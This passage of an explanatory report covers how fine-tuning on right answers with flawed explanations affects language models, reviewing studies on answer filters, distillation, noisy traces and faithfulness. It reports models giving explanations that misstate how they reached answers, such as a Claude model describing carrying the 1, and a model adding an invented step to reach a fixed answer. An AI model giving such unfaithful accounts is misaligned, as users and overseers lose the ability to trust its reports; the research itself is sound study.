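# Training on wrong explanations: how models learn right answers and poor reasoning together

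## Right answers with wrong explanations

A language model can answer a question and also explain the reasons for its answer. Researchers often call this explanation a "rationale". The answer and the explanation can each be right or wrong, and training can make a model good at answers while leaving its explanations poor.

A model can reach the right answer to a word problem through wrong calculations. Suppose a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls, and a model is asked how many remain. It writes that 4 × 12 = 46 and 46 − 20 = 28, so 28 rolls remain. Both calculations are wrong: 4 × 12 is 48, and 46 − 20 is 26. The answer is still right because the first result is 2 too low and the second error adds 2.

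This solution gets full marks on an answer-only test, which measures answer accuracy, the share of questions whose final answer matches a key. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, graded a small model this way on GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems. Their grading program compares the number in a marked final line with the key and ignores everything above that line.

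Models produce solutions like the baker's. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in which each round of a procedure reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. A model given this problem treated each of the three moves as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It still gave the right answer, (−7, −1), because every two rounds return a point to where it started, but its solution never mentions this.

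### How a model learns to write explanations

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a huge and varied body of text, then train it further for particular tasks.

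In supervised fine-tuning, one method of further training, developers collect example outputs and adjust the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to reproduce them, token by token. This trains the model to imitate the tokens in a mistaken calculation just as it does any others. The example outputs often come from another model, usually a larger one. Researchers call this distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student.

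In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A score that depends only on the final answer is an outcome reward, and the baker solution above would receive full reward. Process supervision gives feedback on the individual steps instead.

A training example for fine-tuning usually consists of a question, an explanation and an answer. Misra and colleagues enclose the question and the explanation in separate pairs of markers and write four hash signs before the answer. In one of their deliberately useless examples, the question is 655 + 115, and both the explanation and the answer give the sum as 26. Because the parts are separate, an experimenter can change one without changing the others. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) did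 this with questions about short passages, writing explanations that cite the wrong fact from the passage and following them with the right answer.

### Before the answer or after it

A trace is an explanation written before the answer, as a series of steps meant to lead to it. A model computes each token from the tokens before it, so a trace can affect the answer, while a justification written afterward cannot. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared the two on the same exam problems. The traces came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. The justifications came from a different model, DeepSeek V3, which was asked to argue that R1's answers were correct.

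A trace that appears before an answer did not necessarily produce it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gives a clear example. Julia buys a package of plastic spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3, and 12 are left, so the package held 10. The researchers had told a model to write working that ends in a particular wrong answer, 4. The model set up the equation, solved it correctly for 10, and then subtracted 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to reach 4. The text looks like a trace but ends like a justification, with a step added only to reach an answer fixed beforehand. If the required answer had been correct, checking the answer would not have revealed any problem.

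### The four combinations

With two things that can be right or wrong, there are four cases. The table shows them for the baker's rolls.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation right | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 − 20 = 28. Answer: 28 | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 − 20 = 28. Answer: 31 |
| Explanation wrong | 4 × 12 = 46; 46 − 20 = 28. Answer: 28 | 4 × 12 = 46; 46 − 20 = 26. Answer: 26 |

From here on, this report mainly covers training examples that pair a right answer with a wrong explanation. Researchers study this combination partly because models trained on it can match the answer accuracy of models trained on right explanations. The other combinations are easy to confuse with this one, but results on them are not evidence about it.

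Misra and colleagues damaged correct GSM8K solutions in three ways and fine-tuned a model on them. In the first version, a program put an error into an equation and carried it through to a wrong final answer. In the second, it did the same and then restored the right answer. In the third, the working stayed correct and only the answer was wrong. After fine-tuning on undamaged examples, the model solved 43.61% of the test questions, counting a question as solved if either of two attempts was right. With every example damaged, it solved 13.80%. That figure is an average over all three versions, two of which teach wrong answers, so it doesn't prove on its own that wrong explanations ruin a model. Correct working with a wrong answer did the most harm, followed by wrong working with a wrong answer, and wrong working with a right answer did the least.

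Wrong explanations paired with right answers differ in whether their steps lead to the answer given. In the baker example, the bad arithmetic still produces 28, the number the model gives as its answer. In the examples where Misra and colleagues damaged the working but restored the right answer, the working generally ends in a different number from the one on the answer line. A model may not learn the same thing from both kinds of example.

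Wrong explanations also vary in how serious their errors are. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) sorted 237 solutions that three leading models had written to difficult physics questions. Of these, 130 had a right answer and sound reasoning, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer and at least one false step. Only two of those 24 had an error in the argument that the answer depended on. In the other 22, the errors were slips that could not change the result, false remarks on side issues, or mistakes in a line of thought that the model repaired or used only to explore.

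Mang and colleagues applied a stricter standard in mathematics. Their largest category of flawed solution, with 34 of 131 cases in one small model, consists of operations performed without checking that they are allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out that *x* is zero. Other categories are harder to excuse, such as numerical coincidences (striking out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4) and the "miracle step" of their title, a jump from confused working straight to the correct expression. Among leading models of 2025, they found such flaws behind 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions, because the researchers had picked 32 problems that a weaker model got right only through unsound reasoning.

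### Correct, faithful, helpful

Whether an explanation is any good breaks down into separate questions, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

An explanation is correct if its stated facts and steps are true and each follows from what came before. The baker's explanation fails this test, and anyone who can multiply can check this without knowing how the model works.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Reading an explanation more carefully won't show whether it is faithful. For example, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. The model used parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit exactly. When asked how it had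 got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the way the model did it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The tracing method captures only part of the computation, even on short prompts, so this account of how the model adds is incomplete.

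An explanation can also be faithful but incorrect. If a model reduced 16/64 by striking out the 6s and reported doing so, it would have described its method accurately, but the method is invalid. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes describing how a model decided from giving a sound argument for its answer.

An explanation can help a reader without being faithful to how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imagined system that highlights words in its input as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. People using it would get better at telling good outputs from bad, because the explanations look more sensible when the output is right, even though the highlighted text had no part in the decision.

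Readers' ratings are a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text they had seen helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. For the separately written justifications, 83% of responses were positive, compared with 56.5% for the real traces, even though the justifications came from a different model that had played no part in finding the answer. Such ratings are closer to a measure of what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people.

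### What people use explanations for

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists purposes of explanation drawn from research on how people explain things to each other, including learning something for future use and checking whether the explainer has understood. A right answer with a wrong explanation serves a learner poorly, because the explanation is the part that carries over to the next problem. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined model-written feedback on statistics exams and found some errors that students could easily spot, such as a refusal to accept 30 cents for 0.30 euro. The more worrying errors were convincing but wrong explanations of statistical concepts, which students were unlikely to notice.

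Checking a model's reasoning is also difficult. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's moral judgement of a scenario together with its reasoning, in which the researchers had often planted a flaw. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves, but in only 39% of those with a crucial step missing. Even the 39% somewhat overstates their ability to detect flaws, since they also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Their trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (0.82), and those who agreed tended to find fewer errors. Moral judgements have no answer key, so the result may not transfer to arithmetic. If it does, a right answer would discourage readers from checking the working.

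Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with AI answers they could not check, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw a trace accepted 75.0% and 54.0%, and those who saw a justification accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. The researchers conclude that both kinds of text make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. The results barely support this for wrong answers. The trace made almost no difference, and the justification's roughly four extra percentage points amount to about four judgements, since each group judged about a hundred wrong answers. It is safer to conclude that neither text made people noticeably better at rejecting wrong answers. People who saw a text arguing both for and against the answer accepted somewhat fewer of the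 wrong ones, 46.9%.

Explanations are also used as training material, and here the interests of readers and developers can differ. Participants in a study by Bhambri and colleagues found DeepSeek R1's long traces the hardest to follow of four kinds of explanation, yet most of the student models in the study did best when trained on them. A developer who selects explanations by the accuracy they produce may therefore have no reason to notice what is wrong with them. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the flaws can spread when student models learn from their teachers' flawed traces and when test sets use model-written solutions as their reference.

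## How wrong explanations get into training data

### Explanations that people wrote

Before language models could write usable explanations, researchers paid crowdworkers, people who do short tasks online, to write them. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Workers saw each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote a reason. For example, if the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second says the adult is walking away empty-handed, the reason they contradict each other is that a hand holding a stick isn't empty.

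The online form blocked explanations of fewer than three words and plain copies of either sentence. Some workers got around this with templates such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]", which fit almost any pair and explain nothing. The researchers searched for these templates, found them in 11% of cases, and collected new explanations for those. They also graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. Many of these errors were omissions. Workers who should have justified several points often justified only one, because shorter answers took less time.

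The next large collection, CoS-E, was much worse. Rajani, McCann and colleagues built it on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and described it in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019). Workers saw the question, the options and the right answer, and explained why that answer was the most appropriate. Only one worker explained each question, and the researchers acknowledge that many explanations remained noisy after their checks. For example, the right answer to a question about what you fill with ink to print is "printer", but the explanation in the dataset is "health complications".

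In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand and found that 88.45% added no background knowledge. About half of these gave away the answer ("discount shop retail shop"), and the rest did not ("This word is most relevant"). An explanation that adds nothing isn't necessarily false, so the figure isn't an error rate like the one from the e-SNLI audit. It also covers only the later version of CoS-E, which has five options per question. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) uses the earlier, three-option version because its explanations are better.

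Another team built ECQA on the same questions to fix these problems, with explanations that also cover why the other options are wrong. Crowdworkers who compared 120 pairs for Sun and colleagues thought that 85.8% of the ECQA explanations added useful knowledge, against 30.0% for CoS-E. The CoS-E figure is well above the 11.55% implied by the researchers' own sorting, so the results depend a good deal on who judges. ECQA explanations also gave away the answer 83.3% of the time. This is a problem if a model receives the explanation as input, because the model can pick out the answer without using the reasoning, though it is not a defect for a human reader. ECQA explanations always begin with the correct option, which makes the shortcut even easier.

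Models trained on these collections gave early evidence that a model's answers can be much better than its explanations. Camburu and colleagues trained one model that gave the right label for 84% of sentence pairs. It labelled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, but only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 were correct. The researchers had chosen this version for its label accuracy alone. Another design, which wrote the explanation first and derived the label from it, lost about two points of label accuracy but raised the share of correct explanations to 64.27%.

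Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained a larger Google model to give an answer and then an explanation. Five crowdworkers saw the question, the answer and the explanation, and the explanation passed if most of them judged that it supported the answer. On e-SNLI, the model's accuracy was 92.3% and 90% of its explanations passed. On CoS-E, its accuracy was 82.7%, but only 30% of its explanations passed. The datasets' own explanations passed 78% of the time for e-SNLI and 16% for CoS-E. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove that bad training explanations caused the low pass rate on CoS-E, but they are the most likely cause.

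An automatic score in the same study suggests that the model had learned to write like CoS-E. The score measures how closely an explanation's wording matches the one in the dataset. On CoS-E, the model scored 5.17, while explanations that the researchers wrote themselves scored 0.51.

By 2021, models could write better explanations than those in the worst of these collections. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a few examples from CoS-E and asked it to explain other questions. Crowdworkers preferred GPT-3's explanation 44.8% of the time and the dataset's 20.3%, and the rest were ties. GPT-3 still reproduced some of the dataset's flaws, including a recurring phrase about how "rivers flow trough valleys". When the researchers gave it examples they had carefully written themselves, crowdworkers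 preferred its explanation 78.9% of the time and the dataset's 7.2%. People still preferred the human explanations in e-SNLI, and they preferred ECQA's and GPT-3's about equally once GPT-3 had the better examples.

### Keeping traces that reach the right answer

A developer can have a model write thousands of explanations and keep the ones that end in the right answer. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a training loop. The researchers gave a model about ten worked examples and had it write an explanation and an answer for every question in a training set. A program discarded each explanation whose answer was wrong. They fine-tuned the original model on the rest, used the improved model to write a new batch, and repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

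In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it keeps getting wrong. For those, the researchers marked the right option in the prompt and asked the model to justify it. If the new explanation ended in the marked answer, they added it to the training data with the mark removed, as though the model had answered without help. On CommonsenseQA, a model trained on answers alone scored 60.0%. A model trained with the basic loop scored 68.8%, and adding the justifications raised that to 72.5%.

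Zelikman and colleagues state that they assume explanations with right answers are better than ones with wrong answers. That is probably true on average, but their examples include some poor explanations with right answers. One common type states that the answer must have a certain property, then states without support that the chosen option has it.

The same filter is standard in distillation today. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, describe the usual method as sampling traces, keeping those with the correct final answer and fine-tuning on those. When no sample is correct, many pipelines show the model the answer, as STaR did.

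### What the filter lets through

The more often unsound traces reach the right answer by luck, the more of them pass the filter. Suppose a model writes 100 traces for questions with four options. Sixty are sound, and all of these reach the right answer. The other 40 are unsound, and a quarter of them, or 10, reach the right answer by luck. The filter keeps 70 traces, of which 10, or 14%, are unsound.

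Now suppose the answers are numbers, and an unsound trace reaches the correct one only 2% of the time. The filter keeps the 60 sound traces and on average 0.8 unsound ones, so 1.3% of the kept traces are unsound. In general, if *s* is the share of sound traces before filtering and *g* is the chance that an unsound trace reaches the correct answer, the unsound share after filtering is (1 − *s*)*g* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*).

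| Sound traces before filtering | Unsound share kept, 2% luck | 25% luck (four options) | 50% luck (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 60% | 1.3% | 14% | 25% |
| 10% | 15% | 69% | 82% |

In the bottom row, which covers hard questions, the filter can pass more unsound traces than sound ones. This is worrying because developers most want good traces for those questions. Zelikman and colleagues ran into this problem and warn that tasks with a high chance of guessing right, such as yes-or-no questions, produce many poor explanations. They leave open how to filter these out.

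These figures are probably too optimistic for multiple-choice data, because a model with bad reasoning doesn't have to guess at random. CommonsenseQA has five options, so random guessing would score 20%, but Zelikman and colleagues note that simple tricks, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, score about 30%. A model may also remember the answer and explain it badly. A correct option letter confirms very little of an explanation. An explanation of a medical diagnosis can cover symptoms, mechanisms and the reasons for excluding other diseases, and most of that could be false even when the letter is correct.

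Sampling more traces per question doesn't solve the problem. If a model has no sound way to solve a four-option question, eight independent guesses will include at least one right answer 90% of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues made their model's sampling more random to get more right answers, the model produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. On arithmetic, the working it learned to write eventually became meaningless.

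### How often it happens

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions to each of a large set of competition mathematics problems, used a program to separate right answers from wrong ones, and inspected some of the traces with right answers. Four of ten such traces from one of Google's Gemma models were fundamentally flawed, as were two of ten from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Ten traces are far too few for a reliable rate, but both results are well above the 1.3% in the example with numerical answers. The number of attempts may be part of the reason. If a model can't solve a problem soundly but has a 2% chance of reaching the right answer by luck on each attempt, 64 independent attempts would produce at least one right answer 73% of the time.

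One of the flawed traces counts the ways a student can choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin when the four must include English and at least one mathematics course. It correctly counts 3 programmes with both mathematics courses. It then counts the same 3 programmes two more times, once as "English, Algebra, and another math course" and once starting from geometry. The total of 9 is correct only because the two cases it should have counted, programmes with algebra but not geometry and programmes with geometry but not algebra, also contain 3 programmes each.

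Better evidence comes from medicine. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, fine-tuned a small model on a larger model's traces for medical exam questions. A third model then checked individual reasoning steps for factual errors. On the 784 test questions that the small model got right both before and after fine-tuning, the share of flagged steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. If someone used the fine-tuned model as the next teacher, a filter that checks only final answers would keep all of those traces, including the flagged steps.

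The percentages depend on the checker, which was stricter than the human reviewers. It flagged 17.3% of the steps in the teacher's traces on the test questions, while two clinical experts who reviewed a sample put the teacher's error rate at 4.4% and 8.3%. But the experts also found more errors after fine-tuning, with increases of about 13 percentage points across right and wrong answers combined.

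The filter also throws away useful traces. Chandra and colleagues found only minor problems in 6 of 10 wrong-answer traces from Gemma. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), 25,778 of 48,000 traces ended in a wrong answer, and training only on those produced most of the accuracy gains that training on right-answer traces did. A good score after training is therefore weak evidence that the filter picked good reasoning.

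### When the model sees the answer first

Showing a model the answer produces a different kind of bad trace, in which every step may be true. Lee and colleagues tested this with 935 mathematics problems and Qwen3-8B, a model that already scored 95.2% on a standard set of 500 competition problems. The model solved the problems normally in one condition, and in the other it saw the answer and wrote reasoning to reach it. In both conditions, the researchers kept only traces with right answers, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on normal solutions scored 95.1%, and the copy trained on reasoning written after seeing the answer scored 78.9%.

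The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the traces written with the answer in view, compared with 26.6% of the normal traces. The model was justifying a known answer instead of working one out, and the copy trained on these traces learned to do the same. Most of the drop in score came from the instruction to reason toward the answer. When the researchers left the answer visible but used more neutral instructions, the score recovered to about 94%.

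This seems to conflict with STaR, where justifications of known answers raised accuracy. But STaR started with a much weaker model and used justifications only for questions the model had missed, while Qwen3-8B had almost nothing to gain on this test. The type of question may also matter, since STaR's clear gain on CommonsenseQA came from multiple-choice questions and Lee and colleagues found no harm on multiple-choice tests.

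A small number of such traces may still affect the explanations. In the medical study, the teacher had seen the answer when it wrote 870 of the 20,356 training traces, or 4.3%. When Jiang and colleagues left these out and trained again, the increase in flagged steps shrank by about a quarter. But traces from a weaker teacher did less damage, even though a larger share of them, 11.0%, came from prompts that showed the answer.

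Ling and colleagues tested four models with and without the answer and found that knowing it did not consistently improve the models' ability to spot errors in other traces or the automatic scores for their own explanations.

### Errors that researchers add on purpose

Researchers who want to isolate the effect of wrong explanations often start with correct examples and damage them, because naturally flawed traces are harder to use. Someone first has to find the flaws. These traces also tend to come from harder questions, so comparing a model trained on them with one trained on sound traces mixes the effect of flawed reasoning with the effect of question difficulty.

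The crudest method is to swap in the working from another problem. The baker's question from earlier keeps its answer, 28 rolls, but gets the working for a problem about plastic spoons, even though every step of that working may be correct. Researchers have done this with traces for mazes. A second method is to change a fact. Bhambri and colleagues did this with explanations that cited the wrong part of a passage. A third method, which Misra and colleagues used, is to carry a wrong number through the working and restore the right answer at the end. Experimenters have used six types of arithmetic error.

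Some experiments that look similar change the answer as well as the reasoning. Chandra and colleagues had a model write traces full of invented formulas and false lemmas, then mixed them into good training data, where they made up 25% to 100% of the total. All of the flawed traces ended in wrong answers, so the drop in accuracy they report can't be attributed to the bad reasoning alone.

Restoring the right answer avoids this problem, but the reasoning then no longer leads to the answer. The example may therefore teach the model that an answer need not follow from the reasoning.

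## What fine-tuning does with an explanation and an answer

### The two parts of the loss

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. The model assigns a probability to each token of the example output, based on the question and the preceding output tokens, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for this loss when the training output is a trace followed by an answer.

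Call the question *x*, the trace *e* and the answer *a*, and write *p*(*a* | *x*, *e*) for the probability of the answer given the question and the trace. The loss then splits in two:

loss = −log *p*(*e* | *x*) − log *p*(*a* | *x*, *e*)

The first part of the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write this trace for this question, whether the trace is right or wrong. The second part falls as the right answer becomes more probable after the question and the trace, even if the answer doesn't follow from the trace.

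In an invented example, a model at first gives the baker's faulty working a probability of 1 in 10,000, mainly because it gives 48 a much higher probability than the 46 that appears in the working. Given that working, it gives the answer 28 a probability of 0.90. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the working to 0.20 and the probability of the answer given the working to 0.99.

| | Trace part | Answer part | Loss |
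|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −log 0.0001 = 9.21 | −log 0.90 = 0.11 | 9.32 |
| After fine-tuning | −log 0.20 = 1.61 | −log 0.99 = 0.01 | 1.62 |

The loss falls by 7.70, and 7.60 of that comes from learning to reproduce the faulty reasoning. This imbalance is typical because a reasoning trace usually has far more tokens than an answer.

### Two routes to the answer

A model can reduce the answer part of the loss by getting the answer from the trace, for instance by copying the last number, or from the question, as a model trained without traces would. The loss is the same either way, so the model will tend to learn whichever is easier.

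Copying a stated answer is often easiest for a model. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model given correct working that ended in a wrong answer mostly repeated that answer. The model could use the steps, since its accuracy was 58% with the answer line removed, compared with 6% when it saw only the question.

A model is more likely to learn the direct route from question to answer, bypassing the explanation, when the question gives the answer away. Wang and colleagues warn that such patterns can lead a student model to treat writing the explanation and choosing the answer as "two independent processes". *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) tests this with models trained on artificial arithmetic problems, some of which included a number whose value correlated directly with the answer. Throughout training, the models skipped the written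 steps more on those problems than on the full test set. A model can also use both routes at once. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases in which the answer comes "fully or partly" from a process that the written reasoning leaves out.

Swapped traces remove the first route. If experimenters assign traces to problems at random, the trace is independent of the question and answer together, so *p*(*x*, *a*, *e*) = *p*(*x*, *a*) *p*(*e*). It follows that

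*p*(*a* | *x*, *e*) = *p*(*x*, *a*) *p*(*e*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*e*)) = *p*(*a* | *x*)

The trace carries no information about the answer, so a model that let it influence the answer would have a higher loss on average. If the model can get 28 from the question with probability 0.70, the answer part of the loss is 0.36 whatever the trace contains. The model can reduce this part only by getting better at answering from the question, which the answer-only baseline also learns to do. Meanwhile, the trace part trains the model to write working that has nothing to do with the problem. Maze experiments, described later, test this case.

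Damaged traces, by contrast, usually keep some information about the answer. If the working ends in 26 and the answer line gives 28, the model can learn that the answer is close to the last number in the working. If the working in every example ended exactly 2 too low, the model could learn to add 2.

Removing the first route helps the model learn the second only if the model is capable of learning it. In *Show Me How It's Done*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four sizes of a Google model on nested sums in which only the last digit of each result counts. Without explanations, all four scored about 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With short step-by-step explanations, the three larger models scored at least 98%. The question fully determines the answer here, so the explanations add no information in principle. They help because they break the calculation into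 steps the model can manage. The derivation therefore predicts that swapped explanations would leave these models near 11%, but might do no harm on an easy task.

Relying on the trace is risky because the model trains on traces from the dataset but at test time has to use one that a model has written. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, trained a classifier to answer commonsense questions using people's explanations from ECQA. It scored 94.5% when given such explanations at test time and 25.3% when given model-written ones, below the 33.8% of a classifier that had no explanations. Further training on model-written explanations raised the score to 46.0%. Kunz and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to tell reliable information in the explanations from unreliable information. Training on poor explanations can teach a model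 not to depend on them too much, which protects its answers but weakens the link between explanation and answer.

Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen the link between explanation and answer by also training the student on explanations for wrong answers. They had the teacher write an explanation for a wrong answer, gave it to the student along with the question, and trained the student to produce that wrong answer. The same question now had different answers depending on the explanation, so the student couldn't rely on the question alone. Only the answer tokens counted toward this part of the loss, so the student didn't learn to write the misleading explanation. Students trained this way were about as accurate as the others, and their explanations predicted their answers better.

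The independence argument applies only to the traces in the training data, which experimenters assigned without regard to the question. When the model writes its own trace at test time, it has already read the question, so its words could vary with the answer in ways that no reader would notice. The model also computes internal values at every token, which later tokens can use. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, showed that these values can affect the answer even when the text is only a row of dots. They took the values stored at the dots for one addition question and put them into the model's run on another. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. A trace that looks irrelevant may therefore still help produce the answer.

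### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Whether errors in the training traces appear in the model's own explanations depends partly on how they are distributed.

Suppose many training traces contain the step 7 × 8. 40% of them give 56, and the other 60% are spread evenly over twelve wrong numbers, at 5% each. A model that matches these frequencies gives 56 a probability of 0.40. If it always picks the most probable token, it writes 56 every time, although most of its training examples were wrong. But if the wrong 60% all give 54, it writes 54 every time and is wrong more often than its data. If it instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, it is wrong 60% of the time in both cases.

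This derivation assumes that the model learns the frequencies perfectly. *Transcendence* (2024) gives a more general version, in which favouring the most probable output works like a majority vote among the experts who produced the training data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that the experts' errors are uncorrelated.

In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) fine-tuned a small model on 20,000 worked additions in which a program had replaced digits at random. The model still learned to add perfectly when 70% of the digits in every example were corrupted, but it learned nothing at 90%. A simple calculation suggests why it failed at the higher level. If a corrupted digit is equally likely to become any of the nine others, then at 70% corruption the right digit still appears 30% of the time, and each wrong one only about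 8%. At 90%, each of the ten digits appears 10% of the time, so the right one no longer stands out.

When Havrilla and Iyer trained the model on sums without worked steps, accuracy fell steadily as the share of corrupted examples rose. A likely reason is that a particular ten-digit sum almost never recurs, whereas a step such as adding 7 and 5 occurs thousands of times across the traces, so the right result can outnumber the wrong ones. Havrilla and Iyer suggest instead that with traces, the model needs fewer examples and can check several earlier steps. Their program also corrupted the final answers, so the experiment tests how models handle random errors, not how they learn from wrong traces with right answers.

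Errors that carried through the rest of the calculation did much more damage. Once the chance of corrupting a newly created number exceeded 50%, the model failed on every task. An early mistake of this kind makes all the later steps unreliable, so the model has fewer correct steps to learn from. Scattered errors also reduce performance in other settings. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) reports that models trained on two-step problems with noisy steps could still handle new combinations, but less well as the noise increased.

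*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of random and consistent errors. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Always choosing the most probable token, the largest of the main models solved 52.8% of test problems when the errors were random and 35.5% when they followed one false rule for each type of problem.

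Krestnikov also measured how the model divided its probability between the correct solution and all possible wrong ones. The correct solution got 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the consistent rule, where 50% would mean no preference. With random errors, the model therefore only modestly preferred the correct solution, and part of its advantage in solving problems probably came from the wrong solutions splitting the remaining probability. In a related test, when 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

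Errors in real training traces are often consistent. A teacher model tends to repeat its mistakes, and the e-SNLI workers who used templates produced the same empty explanation many times. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found that a model trained on its own earlier answers to addition problems did worse than one trained on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy. A developer who distils from a single teacher shouldn't expect the teacher's errors to average out in the student.

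### Explanations after the answer

If the answer comes first, the loss becomes −log *p*(*a* | *x*) − log *p*(*e* | *x*, *a*). The model has to get the answer from the question alone, so the explanation can affect the answer only by changing the parameters during training. At test time, a developer can stop the model after the answer.

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) compared the two orders by fine-tuning three small models on explanations from a larger one. They also shuffled the words within each explanation. The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA, where guessing would score 20%.

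| Training output | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| Explanation, then answer | 67.2% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| Answer, then explanation | 70.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 34.6% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 69.6% | 72.2% | 71.1% |

The explanations helped most when they came after the answer, and in that position their word order hardly mattered. Certain words seem to provide most of the benefit. When Wadhwa and colleagues kept only the words that a mathematical test identified as most important for the answer, GPT-2 scored 71.3%. When they chose words by a simpler method based on similarity of meaning, it scored only 63.8%, barely above training on answers alone. The content of an explanation can therefore improve a model's answers even if the text makes no sense as an argument.

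Models trained to write shuffled explanations before the answer did very badly. Even if a model can ignore a useless trace, it has to write the shuffled text first and may never reach a proper answer. On another test with two options per question, where guessing would score 50%, all three models trained this way scored below 46%, so they probably often gave no usable answer. Similarly, when the researchers replaced most of the words with a placeholder, the models often kept writing placeholders up to the length limit. A swapped trace is ordinary text that a model can learn to write and finish, so these results don't show that swapped traces would do the same harm.

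### One reasoning sequence for both

A model can also write a reasoning sequence first and then use it for both the answer and the explanation. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) tested this design in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*. One task was to follow a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons that ends in one of two classes. The reasoning sequence was a short code listing the results of the comparisons. The model then received a command to either answer or explain, and it produced the two separately, so neither could influence the other.

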